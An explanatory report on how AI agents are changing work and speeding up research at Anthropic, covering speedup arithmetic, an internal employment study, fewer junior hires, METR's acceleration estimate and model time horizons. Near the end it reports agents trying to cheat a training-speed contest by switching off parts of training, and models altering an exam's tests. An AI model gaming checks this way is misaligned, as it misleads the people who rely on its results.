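In May 2026, six months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production codebase. Before Claude Code was released in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. A widely shared post misreported this share of code as the share of Anthropic's engineers who had "moved to agents", an error that State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* pointed out.

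The post confused a task with a job. Writing code is a task, but an engineer's job also includes deciding what to build, finding out why it fails and persuading colleagues to use it. Research also needs chips, and some experiments take weeks however quickly somebody writes the code. AI can therefore do a task without doing the whole job, and it can do many people's jobs without speeding up research to the same extent.

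### From tasks to jobs to research

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of somebody's working time by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take an hour now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours, so the whole job speeds up by this factor:

```
1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
```

If AI makes 30% of the work ten times faster, p is 0.3 and s is 10. The hour shrinks to 0.73 hours, and the whole job goes 1.37 times faster. The same arithmetic explains why a much faster kernel may barely speed up a complete model. The figures in this table are illustrative:

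| Share of time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 16.81 | 20 |

Once AI is fast at a task, making it faster still achieves little. Extending it to more of the job helps much more.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of work, but people tend to do more of whatever starts taking less time. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied this to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research still needed as much code as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of research and code, so an eightfold increase in code would be impossible.

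Kwa therefore used a standard economic model in which extra code is still useful without a matching increase in other work, but has diminishing returns. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the other work has not increased, total output rises by the square root of the increase in code, so 8 times as much code gives about 2.83 times the output. Kwa also varied how easily code can substitute for other work, and got a range of 2.75 to 2.91 times under reasonable assumptions.

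This estimate depends heavily on whether the new code is as valuable as the old. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for a figure near the middle of that range would cut Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code would give a gain of around twofold per researcher. People also have AI write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa mentions METR staff redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. After weighing these problems, Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5-fold per researcher.

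The gain for research as a whole is smaller because computing power matters too. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier criticized Anthropic's staff survey. It puts the speed of AI research at roughly labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. If eight times as much code means that researchers get 2.83 times as much done, research would speed up only 1.77 times with the same computing power. To double the speed of research, each researcher would have to get about 3.5 times as much done.

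### What Anthropic measured inside the company

Anthropic has studied its own staff in more detail than any outsider could. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) combines employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for several jobs, staff surveys, calendars and interviewers' notes. The researchers also interviewed 17 employees to help interpret the numbers, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study.

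By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organization, they were working 19. Agents' hours had first exceeded employees' hours that spring. The count covers sessions that employees started themselves, includes the time of each helper agent working in parallel, and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. Wilmers and colleagues assumed that employees worked 40 hours a week. The ratio measures how much Anthropic uses agents. It does not mean that AI does six-sevenths of the company's work, because an agent's hour and an engineer's hour may produce very different amounts of useful work.

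Output per person is a more relevant measure. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes to the code) as in December 2025. Sales staff closed more deals, and lawyers processed more contracts. But the company had roughly tripled in size within a year and its revenue had grown sharply, which could explain some of these increases, since salespeople close more deals when more customers want the product.

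To separate the effect of AI from the company's growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted engineers as adopters from their first month with at least five agent sessions, then checked whether their output rose more than that of colleagues who had not adopted agents. This controls for changes that affect everyone in a given month and for lasting differences between individuals. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the timing was not random. Engineers chose when to adopt, and someone starting a project that needs a lot of new code has a good reason to start using agents that month.

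They also checked whether the agents' code was worse by comparing it with code that the same person wrote by hand and committed in the same month and directory. Colleagues were no more likely to reverse the agents' code, or to delete it within 90 days. This is reassuring about obvious faults and partly answers the worry that the extra code is junk. However, engineers may give agents the easier tasks, and useless code can survive for 90 days if nobody looks at it.

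### Human attention as the bottleneck

Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If that share is typical, doubling the model's speed would shorten a session by only a tenth, while immediate replies from the person would make it five times faster. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Employees can't read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read it all at 250 words a minute, which is about 300,000 words for a 40-hour week. Staff have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents, reviewing their plans and building dashboards to monitor them. Its share rose from 10% to 22%, according to an automated classifier that read 2,000 one-line summaries of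 chats. The figure describes what people use Claude for, not how they spend the day, though some press reports presented it as 22% of employees' time.

The median employee's time in meetings also rose by 20% in a year. Some of that comes from the company's growth, but it rose by 16% even among technical staff who do not manage anyone. Quiroz-Gutierrez interprets this as a shift towards coordination and decisions, with agents doing more of the repetitive coding.

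Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects these findings to an old idea from safety research, that automation changes people's work and not just reduces it. One product design team at Anthropic used to write short pieces of text for the company's website. In spring 2026 it began using AI for this and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude.

Hochstein also noticed that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer. The waiting time is a serious problem only if the work the agents could have done is valuable, and neither commits nor agent hours measure its value.

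### Fewer junior engineers

As Anthropic's work changed between March 2025 and June 2026, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all technical employees. Their share of non-technical hires barely changed. Advertisements for junior technical jobs have fallen especially sharply since December 2025, the month after Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

According to the study, the technical teams that used Claude most began to discuss needing fewer juniors in January 2026, as people found they could leave more and more coding and bug-finding to the model. One employee said the boost to performance engineers stood out, and that the kind of person the company was looking for had changed practically overnight. In April the engineering and research teams made junior technical hiring a lower priority.

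In a survey that month, about a third of the managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had cut back on hiring because of AI. Wilmers and colleagues also used a classifier to analyse interviewers' evaluations of several thousand people hired since 2024, and found that the emphasis had shifted from technical expertise and the ability to implement things towards autonomy and judgement. This fits Hume's account of the work left to engineers. It is also bad news for the new graduates whom the old exam helped Anthropic to find, because judgement is hard to demonstrate without experience.

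The share of juniors can fall without their number falling. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that Anthropic still hires more technical staff than before. If its technical hiring had tripled, for example, 9% of the new total would be the same number of juniors as 27% of the old one. The managers' answers and the steady share of juniors in non-technical jobs both suggest that AI reduced demand for juniors. But a company growing this fast might have wanted more experienced engineers anyway.

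According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), researchers quoted in the Guardian also questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, as it came out shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. Anthropic sells the agents whose benefits it was measuring, and it published only totals and charts, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. The hiring figures are probably the most reliable part because a company knows whom it has hired, but the link to AI depends more on what managers told the company.

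### Is research itself going faster?

None of those figures shows whether Anthropic is making better models sooner. METR investigated this from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

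METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

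Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could suggest a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of recent models that Anthropic has not released make that interpretation hard to defend.

Faster progress can also come from spending more on training or hiring better people, so it does not by itself show that AI is responsible. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure of this figure, and for less of the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

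Readers can check only part of this reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the matter.

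The estimate is also narrower than some coverage implied. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks like the hiring exam. If models improve more slowly at choosing research directions or managing long projects, a benchmark index will overstate their progress at the whole job.

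Still, the result surprised well-informed people. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Estimates vary so widely that this forecast could have been right, but most public evidence points to a larger effect.

### A different threshold

Claude Opus 4.5 did not reach the AI R&D-4 threshold, which required a model to be able to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. Anthropic's newer threshold is roughly whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress as a whole.

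A model can reach either threshold without reaching the other. If entry-level researchers did a tenth of the work that limits progress, a model that did all their work instantly would speed up research overall by only about 11%, by the formula above. Conversely, as METR had pointed out when it objected to Anthropic's focus on full automation, AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose the direction of the research.

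Anthropic's statements about the doubling changed quickly. In April 2026, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August, its public risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

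METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the speed-up. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It did not say that its current models had already doubled the pace of its research.

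This is compatible with METR's estimate, because not all of the acceleration comes from AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.8 and 2 to settle the argument.

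### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons give a simpler measure of how far models have come since the exam result. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, and estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

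The time horizon rose from about five hours to 27 in a year, an increase of between fivefold and sixfold. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a tenfold increase, but the two horizons come from different tests. METR added harder tasks because the original ones were becoming too short to measure the best models. The comparison therefore shows only the direction and rough size of the change.

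A 27-hour horizon is more than three working days, far longer than the hiring exam, but a model that succeeds only half the time is not reliable enough to leave unsupervised. The tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Newer models are improving on work that is harder to score too, but Newsroom America reports that they still did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This is probably in part because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier in coding and mathematics than in work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

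### Where models still fall short

Even on tasks with exact scores, progress can be slow if people have already found most of the improvements. In July 2026, METR (2026) tested what AI agents could achieve on their own with budgets of up to $10,000. One test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The task resembles the hiring exam, but the agents started from code that many skilled people had spent years improving. The older models in the study improved on that code by at most about 1.5%.

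METR summarized the results with an "expenditure horizon", the level of spending above which an agent costs more than people would for the same progress. The best models had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* contrasts with the estimated $250,000 worth of human effort that went into the contest. Agents were worth using for small improvements, but spending more on them did not replace the community's sustained work.

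The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. They praised one clever low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 but described most of the others as adjustments to settings. The agents also tried several times to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. Entrants' models had similarly altered the tests of Anthropic's exam.

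Newer models do better on a related task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested 18 models on a version of the contest that focuses on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the target, compared with 39.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days.

Claude Fable 5 scored 3,010 after one day and 2,726 at the end (lower is better), so about half of its improvement came after the first day. METR's July study used a different task and scoring, so comparing the two studies does not show exactly how much models improved. The comparison does suggest that METR's result was already out of date for the best models.

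In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar scores on standard tests can therefore perform considerably differently at work, and the same could be true of models with similar cycle counts on the hiring exam.

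In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Epoch AI's work is research and analysis, not performance engineering, and a small organization's standards may be unusual. But these weaknesses resemble those Anthropic's staff described in Claude Opus 4.5 a year earlier, when none of the 18 people surveyed thought it could fully replace a junior researcher.

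The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes the bottleneck Anthropic found internally harder to relieve. A company could save its employees' attention by having one agent check another's work, but an agent that can't recognize the better of two reports is a poor substitute for a human reviewer.
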